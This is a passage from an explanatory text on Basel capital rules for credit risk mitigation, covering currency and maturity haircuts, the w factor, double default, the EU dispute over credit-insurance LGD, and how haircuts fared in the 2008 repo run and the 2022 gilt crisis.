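- Minimum capital: EUR 2.69 million, compared with EUR 1.96 million for euro bonds

Adding the haircuts is cautious because it allows for the worst falls in the bonds and the dollar happening at the same time. If the two were unrelated, a combined ten-day haircut of about 9% would be enough, instead of 12%, and the exposure would be about EUR 30 million. The Basel II text, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in June 2004, let some banks estimate their own haircuts but did not let them reduce the total in this way.

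The same text warned that past data may understate the risk of a pegged currency, and required banks to stress-test such cases. Banks now have to use an 8% haircut for a pegged currency, which is too high if the peg holds and probably much too low if it breaks.

For guarantees and credit derivatives, the haircut reduces the protected amount:

*G*a = *G* × (1 − *H*fx)

*G* is the nominal amount of the protection and *G*a is the amount that counts. Suppose the EUR 60 million guarantee from a bank with a 20% risk weight were for the same amount in dollars. With daily revaluation, the haircut is 8%, because the rules for guarantees start from a ten-day period:

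- Protected part: EUR 60 million × 0.92 = EUR 55.2 million
- Risk-weighted assets: EUR 55.2 million × 20% + EUR 44.8 million × 100% = EUR 55.8 million
- Minimum capital: EUR 4.47 million, compared with EUR 4.16 million for a guarantee in euros

The 2001 draft was stricter. It required a bank to use the 20-day formula meant for secured loans unless the contract provided for remargining. If the bank never revalued the guarantee, it had to count the guarantee's whole remaining life as the time between revaluations. But a bank can revalue a fixed sum in dollars just by looking up the exchange rate, so it has little excuse for not doing this daily.

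The currency haircut is the only one that applies when a bank nets a loan against a deposit. In one of the 2001 examples, a bank nets a $1,000 loan against a euro deposit worth $950, which it revalues once every 250 business days. Under the current rules, the haircut would be 40.7%, so only $563 of the deposit would count, before any deduction for maturity. With daily revaluation, $874 would count.

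### Why banks buy protection that ends early

Before writing the 2001 draft, supervisors in the Group of Ten countries asked more than 50 banks and industry associations how they used credit protection. According to the Basel Committee's *Industry Views on Credit Risk Mitigation* (2000), maturity mismatches were common with credit derivatives, and with netting in the few countries that used it widely. They were rare with guarantees and with collateral for loans.

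Banks usually had little choice, because the market for credit derivatives was thin and protection for longer than five years was particularly hard to find. But some banks wanted only short cover because they were worried about a borrower's next 12 months, not its long-term prospects.

The Committee had suggested three treatments in 1999. Mismatched protection could earn no credit, or it could earn credit subject to an extra capital charge, or supervisors could waive that charge if the protection still had perhaps two or three years to run. Most of the banks preferred the waiver. A few wanted full relief until the last day of cover for banks with good risk management.

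A bank with two years of cover is as well protected today as one with four, so full relief has some logic. But as the 2001 draft explains, when the cover expires the bank is fully exposed to the borrower, and it may be unable to buy new protection or to maintain enough capital without it. New protection will be expensive or unavailable if the borrower's finances have worsened, and other losses may already have reduced the bank's capital. A charge that starts before the expiry date makes the bank build up capital while it still has the protection.

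### The maturity formula

The bank first applies any haircuts and then multiplies the result by a maturity factor:

*P*a = *P* × (*t* − 0.25) / (*T* − 0.25)

*P* is the value of the protection after haircuts, and *P*a is that value adjusted for the maturity mismatch. *T* is the number of years left on the exposure, capped at five. *t* is the number of years left on the protection, capped at *T*. If the pledge on the loan in the running example ends after two years, *P* is multiplied by 1.75 / 3.75, or 46.7%.

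Protection that ends before the exposure does not count if its original term was under one year or if it has less than three months left. *Article 237 Maturity mismatch*, the British version of the European rule, has the same two limits. Neither limit applies if the protection lasts as long as the exposure, so a six-month guarantee of a six-month loan can count in full.

The table shows how the factor changes for a loan with four years left, assuming the original term of the pledge was at least one year. The last column uses the dollar bonds, which are worth EUR 66.4 million after haircuts.

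| Time left on the pledge | Share that counts now | Share under the 2001 proposal | Exposure under the current rule (EUR million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 100% | 100% | 33.6 |
| 3 years | 73.3% | 75% | 51.3 |
| 2 years | 46.7% | 50% | 69.0 |
| 1 year | 20% | 25% | 86.7 |
| 6 months | 6.7% | 0% | 95.6 |
| 3 months or less | 0% | 0% | 100 |

The 2001 proposal used the ratio *t*/*T*, which gave more credit than the current rule until less than a year remained, and then gave none. Suppose the dollar bonds stayed at EUR 66.4 million after haircuts. After one year, the pledge would have one year left and the loan three, so a third of that value would count and the exposure would be EUR 77.9 million. A day later, the exposure would be EUR 100 million, and the bank would need another EUR 1.77 million of capital.

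Subtracting 0.25 from both numbers avoids this jump, because the credit has already shrunk to zero by the time the pledge has three months left. Under the current rule, the exposure rises from EUR 69.0 million today to EUR 81.9 million after one year, EUR 92.6 million after 18 months and EUR 100 million after 21 months. Some banks in the 2000 survey suggested a sliding scale of this kind to give the lender a reason to act as its protection ran down.

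The survey also identified a weakness in using a simple ratio. It would treat a ten-year loan with five years of protection the same as a two-year loan with one year of protection, although the bank has five years rather than one to prepare for the protection's expiry. Under the current rule, the bank gets credit for 42.9% of the protection's value on the two-year loan and 100% on the ten-year loan, because *T* cannot exceed five. This cap works much like the waiver that most banks wanted, except that the protection must have at least five years left.

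The condition on the original term still creates a sharp cut-off. A new one-year guarantee of EUR 60 million on the example loan counts as EUR 12 million, but the same guarantee with a term one day shorter counts as zero.

### Which dates to use

CRE22 requires banks to define both maturities conservatively, using the longest possible remaining time for the exposure and the shortest possible for the protection. The maturity used in the formula can therefore differ from the one stated in the contract.

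The exposure's effective maturity includes any grace period. If the company has 30 days to make good a missed repayment, its four-year loan has an effective maturity of about 4.08 years, and a guarantee that ends on the due date counts for 97.9% of its value. If the company could also extend the loan by a year, *T* would reach its maximum of five years, and the same guarantee would count for 78.9%.

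The most important terms in the protection contract are call options, which allow one party to end the contract early. If the seller of a credit derivative has a call option, the protection's maturity is the first call date. Suppose a bank with a 20% risk weight sells four-year protection on EUR 60 million of the example loan but can end the contract after one year. The maturity adjustment factor is 20%, so only EUR 12 million counts as protected, and the lender's minimum capital is EUR 7.23 million. A lender that used the contract's four-year date would report EUR 4.16 million, EUR 3.07 million too little.

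This rule is consistent with the ban on unilateral cancellation, because Basel II allows the protection to be shorter than the loan but does not allow the provider to shorten the agreed maturity afterwards. A call date fixed at the start therefore shortens the protection for capital purposes, while a general right to cancel disqualifies it.

A call option held by the bank is less of a concern, because the bank can choose to keep the protection. The exception is when the bank has a strong incentive to end the contract at the first call date, such as a fee increase. If the fee on a four-year contract rose from 1% to 4% after two years, the bank would have to treat the protection as lasting two years. The increase has to depend only on time, not on the borrower's credit quality.

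The wording on incentives has become looser. In 2004 a "positive incentive" in the original terms was enough to shorten the maturity, but CRE22 now refers to a "strong incentive". It does not specify how large a fee increase must be to qualify, so a bank and its supervisor could disagree about whether a small one counts.

Deposits can also have a maturity mismatch. The company's EUR 10 million deposit reduces the exposure by the full amount only if the company cannot withdraw it before the loan is due. Under the conservative reading, a deposit the company could withdraw at any time would have no remaining maturity, so it would not reduce the exposure on a four-year loan.

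### The complete calculation

With dollar bonds and a two-year pledge, the calculation for the running loan has three deductions. Amounts are in EUR million:

| Step | Collateral that counts | Exposure | Minimum capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value of the bonds | 80.0 | 20.0 | 1.60 |
| After the price haircut | 75.5 | 24.5 | 1.96 |
| After the currency haircut | 66.4 | 33.6 | 2.69 |
| After the maturity factor | 31.0 | 69.0 | 5.52 |

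The early end of the pledge accounts for EUR 35.4 million of the EUR 49 million lost. The currency haircut accounts for another EUR 9.1 million, about as much as the bank would lose if the pledge ended only six months early. A bank negotiating with this company should therefore ask for a longer pledge before it asks for euro bonds.

If the dollar guarantee has a two-year term, the protected part falls from EUR 55.2 million to EUR 25.8 million and minimum capital rises from EUR 4.47 million to EUR 6.35 million.

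### When the order of the steps matters

For a guarantee, the order of the two adjustments makes no difference, because both are multiplications. The British version of the European rule, *Article 239 Valuation of protection*, adjusts for currency first and maturity second. The American rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2025) adjusts for maturity first. Both orders give EUR 25.8 million in the example.

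Collateral is easier to get wrong. The haircuts on the dollar bonds come to EUR 13.6 million. If a bank applied the maturity factor to the full EUR 80 million before subtracting them, it would count only EUR 23.8 million of collateral instead of EUR 31.0 million, and so hold too much capital.

The formula takes both haircuts off the collateral's market value, which gives EUR 66.4 million. CRE22 also describes the currency haircut as applying to collateral that the bank has already adjusted for price changes, which could suggest taking 11.31% off the EUR 75.5 million to get EUR 66.9 million.

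The order has a larger effect when the collateral is worth more than the loan. Suppose the company pledged EUR 160 million of the dollar bonds for two years. After haircuts, they would be worth EUR 132.8 million. CRE22 applies the maturity factor to this whole amount, which gives EUR 62.0 million of credit and leaves an exposure of EUR 38.0 million. Under Article 239, the bank first caps the collateral's value at the exposure amount, so only EUR 100 million goes into the maturity formula, which leaves an exposure of EUR 53.3 million.

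The limit in Article 239 makes more sense, because extra collateral in the first two years does not protect the bank in the last two. Read literally, CRE22 would let a two-year pledge of about EUR 258 million of these bonds reduce the capital requirement to zero, even though the loan would be unsecured for half its remaining life.

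## How supervisors treated mitigants with thin evidence

Haircuts for bonds, shares and currencies can be based on decades of daily prices. Courts rarely strike down pledges, and borrowers and their guarantors rarely fail together, so no comparable record exists for these events. Supervisors faced this lack of data in four disputes, over the w factor, banks' own haircut estimates, "double default" and credit insurance, and did not always respond in the same way.

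### The w factor

In its January 2001 draft, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision gave two reasons why collateral might prove "effectively worthless". A bank might find no buyer for the asset, even at a price well below the one it had assumed. The process of seizing and selling the asset might also fail, a risk that depended on how the contract defined default, how new the documents were and how far courts had tested them. The Committee thought these risks often occurred together, because the documents for lower-quality collateral might also be less reliable.

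The w factor put a price on both risks:

*r*\* × *E* = *r* × max[*E* − (1 − *w*) × *C*A, *w* × *E*]

Here *E* is the exposure, *r* is the borrower's risk weight and *C*A is the collateral's value after haircuts. The left-hand side is the loan's risk-weighted assets, and *w* was normally 0.15. For an exposure of 100 to a borrower with a 100% risk weight:

- With collateral of 50 after haircuts, risk-weighted assets are 100 − 0.85 × 50 = 57.5.
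- With collateral of 100, they are 100 − 0.85 × 100 = 15.
- With collateral of 200, they are still 15, because the second term in the brackets sets a minimum.

Without the w factor, the three results would be 50, 0 and 0. The minimum rose with the borrower's risk weight, from 7.5 at 50% to 22.5 at 150%. If the current rules included the same charge, minimum capital for the running loan, with its EUR 80 million of AA bonds in euros, would be EUR 2.87 million instead of EUR 1.96 million.

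The 0.15 seems to have been a cautious round number, though it can also be interpreted as the probability that a pledge is worthless. If the pledge otherwise delivers its full value after haircuts, a bank with collateral of 50 can expect to recover 42.5, which is exactly what the formula counts. But the Committee cited no failure rate in its rationale, and few lenders would bother with collateral that failed about one time in seven.

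The Committee was willing to set *w* at zero where the supervisor was satisfied that both risks were minimal. Its benchmark was the established government repo market, which has liquid securities and well-tested documents. Among collateralised transactions, only repo-style transactions in cash and government or public-sector securities with a 0% risk weight could qualify. The Committee also set *w* at zero for netting loans against deposits and for guarantees from governments, central banks and banks. For other guarantors, the borrower's risk weight kept some influence:

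*r*\* = *w* × *r* + (1 − *w*) × *g*

With *w* at 0.15, a guarantor with a 20% risk weight (*g*) would have reduced a borrower's risk weight from 100% to 32%, compared with 20% under plain substitution.

The Committee wanted the charge to encourage better risk management, but a flat rate was poorly suited to that. A bank that took company bonds as collateral faced the full 0.15 however good its documents were. The charge also applied to cash collateral under the comprehensive approach, although the simple approach gave a loan secured by cash on deposit a 0% risk weight. The Committee had doubts about this treatment of cash and asked for comments on the right level.

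Banks objected that the haircuts and the new capital requirement for operational risk already covered whatever risk remained, as *Risk.net* reported in *Basel scraps 'w' charge from pillar 1*. ISDA added that losses on repo and credit derivative trades had been minimal and that the contracts were enforceable and effective. In September 2001 the Committee's Capital Group gave way and moved the risk to Pillar 2, where the Committee had already put interest-rate risk in the banking book.

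The objection was only partly right. A haircut covers a fall in the collateral's price before the bank sells it, but not the risk that the bank has no legal right to sell. Operational-risk capital does cover legal failures, but under the simpler Basel II methods it depended on a bank's income, so it did not rise when the bank relied more heavily on collateral. The record of minimal losses was also short, since the market for credit derivatives was less than ten years old. But nobody had produced evidence of losses anywhere near 15%, and the Committee had no data to support the figure.

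### Banks' own haircut estimates

The 2001 draft also let some banks replace the standard haircuts with their own estimates. The argument was that a bank with good price data could measure the volatility of each security, whereas the table of standard haircuts puts thousands of different bonds in the same row. The bank's estimates would also change automatically as markets did. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision expected this option to give banks a reason to improve how they valued and managed collateral.

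The conditions were demanding:

- The bank needed its supervisor's permission, which was open only to banks with a recognised internal model for market risk.
- It had to estimate volatility separately for each security, using the same ten-day period and 99% confidence level as the standard haircuts.
- It had to assume a longer holding period if the collateral's liquidity was in doubt.
- Where past prices might understate the risk, it had to use a stress scenario.
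- It could not reduce the total by assuming that the exposure, the collateral and the exchange rate would move independently.
- It had to use its own estimates for every type of instrument for which it was eligible to do so, which stopped it from choosing them only where they were lower.

Price data are plentiful, so the evidence for these estimates was much better than for the w factor. But a haircut set at 99% confidence depends on price falls that are rare even in a long series. A year has about 250 business days, or 25 separate ten-day periods, so a fall that happens in one period out of 100 should occur about once every four years. A bank with only a year or two of data has to estimate the size of such a fall from smaller movements.

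The estimate then depends heavily on which years the bank uses. The daily volatility of a share index is typically 1% in a fairly quiet year, but it rose above 3% in late 2008. The next table assumes that share prices follow a normal distribution and that the company has pledged EUR 80 million of main-index shares, revalued daily, against the running loan.

| Basis of the haircut | Ten-day haircut | Exposure after collateral (EUR million) |
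|---|---|---|
| Own estimate, daily volatility of 1% | 7.4% | 28.3 |
| Own estimate, daily volatility of 2% | 14.7% | 36.6 |
| Own estimate, daily volatility of 3% | 22.1% | 45.0 |
| Current standard haircut | 20% | 42.6 |

Two banks with identical loans could therefore report quite different capital requirements. A bank that updated its estimates quickly would also need more capital just as markets fell, when capital is hardest to raise.

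In 2004, Basel II allowed banks to use their own estimates, and the 2017 reforms removed that option. The removal fits the general aim of those reforms, but it probably had a more technical reason too. The reforms introduced the output floor, which the European Commission's *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026) describes as a limit on how far internal models can reduce a bank's requirement relative to the standardised approaches. A standardised approach that contained banks' own estimates would have been a poor benchmark for that limit.

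The standard haircut is not necessarily more accurate than a bank's own estimate. A steady utility share and a volatile technology share both get 20% if they are in a main index, and a careful bank could set a more accurate haircut for each. But two banks with the same collateral now take the same amount off its value, and neither can lower its capital requirement by basing its estimate on a calmer period of history.

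### Double default

A guaranteed loan causes a loss only if both the borrower and the guarantor fail. Substitution ignores this, so banks had a good argument in principle for a further discount. The Committee acknowledged the effect in 1999.

The size of that discount depends on how closely the two firms' fortunes are linked. In a standard model, a firm defaults when the value of its assets drops below a threshold, and the correlation between the two firms' asset values measures the link. The table uses the earlier example of a company with a 2% chance of defaulting in a year and a guarantor with a 0.1% chance.

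| Correlation between asset values | Chance that both default in a year | As a share of the guarantor's own risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.008% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.034% | 34% |

The risk in the last row is about 17 times that in the first, but a bank could not tell from experience which row applied to it, because joint defaults are so rare. At a correlation of 0.2, it would expect one joint default for every 12,500 guaranteed loans held for a year.

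The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision looked for a simple substitute for the correlation between guarantor and borrower, so that it could base a discount on it. By January 2001 it had found none that was both prudent and simple enough. It allowed no discount, for this reason and because it considered the potential for perverse incentives "prohibitively high". For example, a discount for any guarantor in a different industry from the borrower would have led banks to look for guarantors that met this test, including some that depended on the borrower in other ways.

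In July 2005 the Committee changed its position for banks using the internal ratings-based approach. When a bank, securities firm or insurer provided certain kinds of protection, the lender could multiply the requirement for the unprotected loan by a factor:

0.15 + 160 × the guarantor's annual probability of default

If the borrower and the guarantor each had a 0.1% chance of default, substituting the guarantor's risk for the borrower's would save nothing, but this formula would cut the requirement to about 31% of its original level. Even a guarantor with almost no chance of default would leave 15% in place. The Committee still could not measure the correlation for a particular pair of firms, and had assumed one cautious set of correlations for all pairs.

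The 2017 reforms removed the formula, and the internal-ratings rules again give no credit for double default. This is the only one of the four cases in which the Committee refused recognition, granted it and then withdrew it. The evidence hardly changed in that time, apart from the troubles of AIG and the bond insurers in 2008.

### Credit insurance and the 45% figure

A credit insurer promises to compensate a bank if a borrower does not pay. A policy can qualify as a guarantee if its terms pass the tests described earlier, so the European dispute is mainly about how much capital the policy saves. The dispute concerns large banks that use the "foundation" version of the internal ratings-based approach. These banks estimate how likely a default is, but the rules prescribe the loss given default (LGD), the share of the exposure that the bank loses in a default. For an insured loan, the bank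 uses the insurer's probability of default and an LGD of 45%.

Capital is proportional to loss given default (LGD). Before the rule took effect in January 2025, many lenders used LGDs of 20–30% or lower for insurers, according to *EU lawmakers float credit insurance reform*, an article in the trade-finance magazine GTR.

The International Credit Insurance and Surety Association (ICISA, 2026), the insurers' trade body, says in a review of the first quarter that nobody chose 45% with credit insurance in mind. It explains that the Basel standards hardly mention the product, so credit insurance gets the figure for ordinary unsecured senior claims. ICISA considers this an oversight. A bank with a policy is a policyholder rather than a lender to the insurer, and Solvency II, the European Union's capital rules for insurers, gives policyholders extra protection.

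The European Banking Authority (EBA) has twice rejected special treatment for insured loans. In March 2020 it concluded that neither the policy arguments nor the available data justified such treatment (EBA, 2024). European lawmakers then asked it to reconsider, specifically by comparing the observed risk of insured loans with the capital that banks must hold against them. In October 2024 the EBA reported that the datasets "still fall short of providing satisfactory data evidence" for a new calibration (quoted by ICISA), and it recommended keeping European rules in line with Basel.

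### What the loss data showed

The main evidence came from Global Credit Data, a non-profit association through which more than 50 banks pool their records of defaults and losses. The International Trade and Forfaiting Association (ITFA), whose members include banks and insurers, commissioned two sets of figures from Global Credit Data and included them in its reply to the EBA, the *Additional Report in relation to Article 506* (ITFA, 2025).

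| | Insured loans that defaulted | Loans to insurers that defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Number of facilities | 151 | 34 |
| Banks contributing | 9 | 11 |
| Period | 2009–2023 | 2000–2020 |
| Average loss | 6% | 15% |

Insurers paid every claim in the first sample in full. The 6% loss reflects only the delay, because the calculation discounts late payments at a market interest rate plus five percentage points. The second sample covers lenders' losses when an insurer itself failed. Lenders lost a smaller share of larger loans, so weighting by loan size lowers the average loss from 15% to 7%.

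The EBA had several objections. The figures were simple averages of past losses, with no allowance for a recession or for the small samples. The average for insured loans left out the unresolved cases, which were 38% of the sample, and the sample contained no case in which the borrower and the insurer had both failed. The sample of failed insurers included only four from the European Union, so it said little about the effect of Solvency II. (The loss for those four was just 4%.)

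The absence of joint failures is a form of survivorship problem. The banks could report full payment because the insurers had survived, but the 45% applies when an insurer fails. ICISA replied that the missing data were unsurprising, since no credit insurer had become insolvent since Solvency II took effect. That is evidence of the insurers' strength, but it doesn't help to estimate the loss if one fails. ITFA's capital calculations give insurers a 0.05% annual chance of default. At that rate, a group of 100 insurers would have one failure every 20 years on average.

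The second sample avoids this problem by looking only at insurers that failed, but most of these were rated between CCC and C before they defaulted, and none was investment grade a year earlier. A lender to a weak insurer usually has time to reduce its exposure or ask for security, but it may not have time if a highly rated insurer collapses suddenly. Rescues also distort the record. The American government saved AIG in 2008 before it could default on its protection contracts, so a database of losses after default cannot show what its customers might have lost.

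### The industry's reply

In June 2025 ITFA responded to each objection. It added the unresolved cases, treating any that had lasted more than six years as finished, and the average loss on insured loans rose only from 5.9% to 6.1%. Allowing for statistical error raised it to between 6.4% and 6.8%. For loans to failed insurers, excluding one facility with no outstanding balance, the average loss was 16%, or 19–22% with the same kind of allowance. The industry's figure of "up to 22%" comes from this range. It is a cautious estimate of the average, so losses on individual loans could be higher.

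ITFA then dealt with the missing joint defaults by calculating what such cases might cost:

Combined LGD = *p* × *L*B × *L*I + (1 − *p*) × *L*S

In this formula, *p* is the chance that the insurer also fails, given that the borrower has defaulted. *L*B is the loss on the borrower, *L*I is the loss on a failed insurer and *L*S is the loss when the insurer survives. ITFA took *L*B as 40%, and its lower estimates were 19% for *L*I and 6.4% for *L*S. With these figures, the bank loses 40% × 19%, or 7.6%, if both default, which is only slightly more than the 6.4% it loses when the insurer survives.

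Like the Committee in 2001, ITFA had too little data to estimate the correlation between borrowers and insurers, so it tried both no extra correlation and an extreme 80%. For the safest borrowers in a severe recession, moving from none to 80% raised *p* from about 2% to 42%, but the combined LGD only rose from 6.4% to 6.9%. The correlation hardly matters in this calculation because the assumed loss on a failed insurer is so low. If that loss were the disputed 45%, the loss from a joint default would be 18%, and the combined LGD at 80% correlation would be 11.3%.

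Using the borrowers' own probabilities of default and the combined LGD, ITFA calculated that a portfolio of five-year insured loans needed a risk weight of 15–16%, compared with 34% under the current rule. By that calculation, minimum capital for EUR 100 million of such loans would be about EUR 1.2–1.3 million, compared with EUR 2.7 million now. ITFA proposed an LGD of 22.5% for loans covered by insurers rated A– or better, which would halve the current requirement.

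The test for the effect of recessions is one of the weaker parts of this reply. ITFA compared losses in bad years with losses in the whole sample and found no significant difference. But the whole sample included the bad years, which supplied 23 to 29 of its 33 loans, so the test was unlikely to find a difference. In one version, the average loss in bad years was 18%, with a 90% confidence interval from 9% to 28%. ITFA attributed the increase over the whole sample to chance and made no adjustment. It also judged that none of the other possible problems on the EBA's standard list, such as unrepresentative data or changes in the market, called for an extra margin.

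The averages also hide a large regional gap. The 19 loans to insurers in the United States and Canada lost 25% on average, with a confidence interval that reaches 38%, while the 14 loans elsewhere lost 3%. If these small samples are representative, the proposed 22.5% is too low for the first group and far too high for the second. ITFA can reasonably reply that even 38% is less than 45%, and that policyholders normally recover more than lenders because their claims rank higher.

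The evidence on disputed claims is stronger. In ITFA's own model, insurers would have to leave roughly a quarter of claims unpaid before insured loans were risky enough to justify the 34% risk weight. If the 151 loans were independent, the absence of any refusals would make a refusal rate above 2% very unlikely. Using only the 93 resolved cases, the limit would be about 3%. The loans are not fully independent, since a few insurers may have covered many of them, but both limits are far below a quarter.

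The data are good evidence that 45% is too high in ordinary times. They are much weaker evidence about a crisis in which a large insurer fails while many of its policyholders are claiming at once, and bank capital is mainly for that kind of event. The EBA's refusal is therefore defensible, although it leaves in place a figure that is itself not based on data on credit insurance.

### The dispute in 2026

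After the refusal in 2024, banks and insurers turned to politicians. GTR's *Credit insurance market braces for Basel 3.1* reported that they would ask the European Commission and lawmakers for a lower LGD, ideally 20%. Leaders at seven large European banks signed a letter arguing that the rule "unduly penalises" an important source of support for lending, according to an ITFA newsletter (2025).

Their main evidence of harm is a fall in the use of credit insurance. The International Association of Credit Portfolio Managers (IACPM, 2026) reports that European banks had insured EUR 129 billion of loans by the end of 2024, supporting more than EUR 300 billion of credit. Volumes had grown by half since 2021 but began to decline in the European Union in the first half of 2025. ICISA's *Response to discussion on the simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework*, sent to the EBA, gives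 the fall as just over EUR 4 billion and equates it with EUR 29 billion less lending to businesses. The EUR 29 billion figure looks too high, because at IACPM's ratio of insured loans to credit supported, EUR 4 billion of insurance would correspond to roughly EUR 10 billion of credit.

Six months of data also can't show that the rule caused the decline. But ICISA says that banks on the standardised approach, which does not use LGD, have been buying more credit insurance, and this suggests that the rule played a part.

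In February 2026 five members of the European Parliament from the Brothers of Italy party proposed cutting the LGD to 22.5%, as GTR reported. They attached the amendment to a largely unrelated package of securitisation reforms. ICISA called the amendment's prospects uncertain. The European Union has since agreed to relax its securitisation rules, according to Law360's *EU Set To Overhaul Securitization Market To Free Up Capital*, but it is unclear whether the amendment survived the negotiations.

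The European Commission's review of bank competitiveness gives the industry another chance. In July the Commission promised to evaluate the treatment of trade finance, for which banks often use credit insurance. ICISA did not expect changes from this review to take effect before mid-2028. Other officials are more wary of insurers. *EU Officials Propose Guardrails for Insurers Participating in Unfunded SRTs* (Duarte, 2026) reported in October that the European Union was considering stricter rules for insurers in significant risk transfers, which are deals that pass part of the risk on a pool of loans to outside investors or insurers. The proposals concern unfunded deals, in which the bank holds only the insurer's promise to pay.

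The United Kingdom will apply the 45% figure from January 2027, though the PRA has reserved the right to reconsider if regulators elsewhere take a different approach. According to ICISA, the American draft rules of March 2026 would give no capital relief for credit insurance.

### Choosing between the responses

Supervisors responded to these cases in four ways: refusal, a flat charge, a conservative standard value and supervisory review. The resulting capital requirements differ greatly. For a EUR 100 million loan at a 100% risk weight, with enough collateral to cover it even after haircuts, refusing to recognise the collateral leaves the requirement at EUR 8 million. The flat charge, known as the w factor, would have left EUR 1.2 million. Under the current standard haircuts and supervisory review, the requirement is zero unless the supervisor adds to it.

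Refusing to recognise a mitigant is easiest to justify when someone can fix the problem. The Reserve Bank of India refused to recognise netting until Parliament changed the law and removed the legal doubt. The lack of data on double default is much harder to fix, because even a large bank would wait generations to see enough joint failures of borrower and guarantor to measure the correlation. Refusal on those grounds is in effect permanent, so supervisors should be ready to defend it on others, such as that failures cluster in a crisis.

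By setting a conservative standard value, supervisors can give partial credit without relying on each bank's estimate, and they leave the burden of proof on the firms that hold the data. This worked to some extent with credit insurance, where the prospect of a lower LGD led banks to pool loss records that nobody had assembled before. But a value borrowed from another product can stay in force because nobody has to justify it. European lawmakers responded by requiring the EBA to review the evidence, but they did not specify what evidence would be enough. The industry has therefore answered one set of objections without knowing whether even a better sample would be accepted.

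Supervisory review suits problems that differ from bank to bank, such as careless documentation. It is less suitable for a risk that every bank shares, because each supervisor may judge it differently and the public may never learn how much capital was added. For rare failures that affect all protection of one kind, a small minimum charge seems better. The charge can be useful even if it is inaccurate, because it leaves some capital in place when the protection fails. The w factor was the wrong design for this because it applied one rate to nearly everything and did not lower the charge for better documentation, but the Committee could have corrected those faults without reducing the charge to zero.

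## How the discounts held up in market stress, and the backstops behind them

Haircuts matter most in a crisis, when borrowers default while their collateral is losing value. Two episodes offer evidence on whether the Basel haircuts are large enough. In 2007–09, lenders stopped accepting some securitised debt as collateral, and in September 2022, British government bond prices fell sharply.

### What repo lenders demanded in 2007–09

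Lenders in the repo market set their own haircuts. A lender that advances $80 against a bond worth $100 applies a 20% haircut. *Securitized banking and the run on repo* (Gorton and Metrick, 2012) reports the haircuts that dealer banks applied to one another on nine classes of collateral, none of them US Treasuries. The average haircut rose from zero in early 2007 to a peak of nearly 50% in late 2008.

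The table compares some of their 2008 averages with the current Basel haircuts, which vary with maturity and are scaled here to the five-day holding period for repos.

| Collateral rated AA to AAA | Average market haircut, 2008 | Current Basel haircut |
|---|---|---|
| Company bonds | 0.9% | 0.7–8.5% |
| Mortgage-backed securities | 17.1% | 1.4–11.3% |
| Securities backed by company loans | 18.7% | 1.4–11.3% |
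| Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) | 53.5% | Ineligible if backed by other securitisations |

The peak average of nearly 50% overstates how far haircuts rose on the securities that dealers still accepted. Three of the nine classes lost their repo market altogether, and Gorton and Metrick counted each of these as a haircut of 100%. If all three had lost their market by the peak, they accounted for 33 percentage points of the average, and the average haircut on the other six was about 25%. The average also weights every class equally, because no data exist on how much of each the dealers used.

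A lender may also raise a market haircut because it distrusts the borrower or is short of capital itself, so a haircut of 50% does not mean that the bond's price halved. These figures therefore can't prove that the Basel haircuts were too low. For most company bonds, the Basel haircut is higher than the one dealers applied in 2008. The vanished markets are a more serious problem for the formula, which assumes that a bank can sell its collateral within days.

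### The dispute over the run on repo

Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2012), in *Sizing Up Repo*, studied a different group of lenders: money market funds and firms that lend out securities, which together supplied about two thirds of the cash that dealers borrowed through repos from outside the dealer system. Weighted by value, the money funds' haircuts on company bonds and private securitisations rose only from about 3–4% to 5–7% between 2007 and 2010. But from late 2008 to late 2009 the funds made no loans against private securitisations.

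Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute the difference to the lenders' skill in handling illiquid bonds. Money funds are badly placed to sell these bonds, so they stopped lending against them. Dealers could handle the bonds but were short of capital, so they kept lending and demanded larger haircuts. The researchers also doubt that repo was central to the crisis. Before the crisis, repos from money funds and securities lenders financed only 3% of private securitisations, while short-term notes called asset-backed commercial paper financed 23%.

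Gorton, Metrick and Ross (2020) replied in *Who Ran on Repo?* that this conclusion was "premature". In a 2004 survey of dealers, money funds made up only about 2% of the bilateral market, where the two sides deal directly, and that market was about three times as large as the one the funds mainly use. Net repo funding to American banks and dealers fell by $914 billion between mid-2007 and early 2009, yet the money funds' lending rose. Much of the lost funding had come from lenders that did not report to any regulator, so it appears in the official accounts only as a statistical discrepancy.

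The reply is persuasive about the gap in the data, but it can't show which collateral the unreported lenders refused. ICMA, a trade body for the international bond market, goes further than Krishnamurthy and colleagues and says the calibration of the original Gorton and Metrick model is fundamentally flawed. Both data sets show that some lenders refused securitised collateral altogether, including top-rated bonds, and this matters more for the Basel haircuts than the size of the run.

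### British government bonds in September 2022

UK government bonds, called gilts, are among the safest collateral a bank can take. Many British pension schemes used liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrowed through repos to buy more gilts. When the government announced its "Growth Plan" on 23 September 2022, gilt yields jumped, which meant gilt prices fell.

The Bank of England's *Further details of SWES scenario* gives the rise in ten-year yields in this episode and in March 2020, when investors rushed to raise cash at the start of the pandemic. Cunliffe (2022), a letter to Parliament from the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, reports that 30-year gilt yields rose by 160 basis points (1.6 percentage points) "in just a few days". The price falls in the table are estimates for bonds that began at face value.

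| Gilt and period | Rise in yield (basis points) | Price fall | Basel haircut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year, ten days to 19 March 2020 | 50 | About 5% | 4% |
| Ten-year, ten days to 27 September 2022 | 133 | About 11% | 4% |
| 30-year, a few days in September 2022 | 160 | About 24% | 2.8% (five days) |

Gilts that pay little interest fell further. *What caused the LDI crisis?* (2024), an article on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, puts the fall on a 20-year gilt at roughly 20% for each percentage point rise in yield.

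A haircut set at 99% confidence should fail occasionally, and March 2020 looks like an ordinary failure of that kind. The 11% fall in September 2022 looks too large to be one. If price changes followed a normal distribution and 4% were the 99% level, a fall of 11% would be a move of about six standard deviations, which should happen less than once in 100 million ten-day periods.

The haircut is least adequate for the longest bonds. The Basel table applies the same 4% to every top-rated government bond with more than five years left, although a 30-year bond is several times as sensitive to interest rates as a six-year one. According to Cunliffe, the largest one-day rise in long yields between 2000 and the crisis was 29 basis points. A rise of that size cuts the price of a 30-year gilt by about 5%, so even before the crisis, one day's loss had exceeded the haircut meant to cover ten days.

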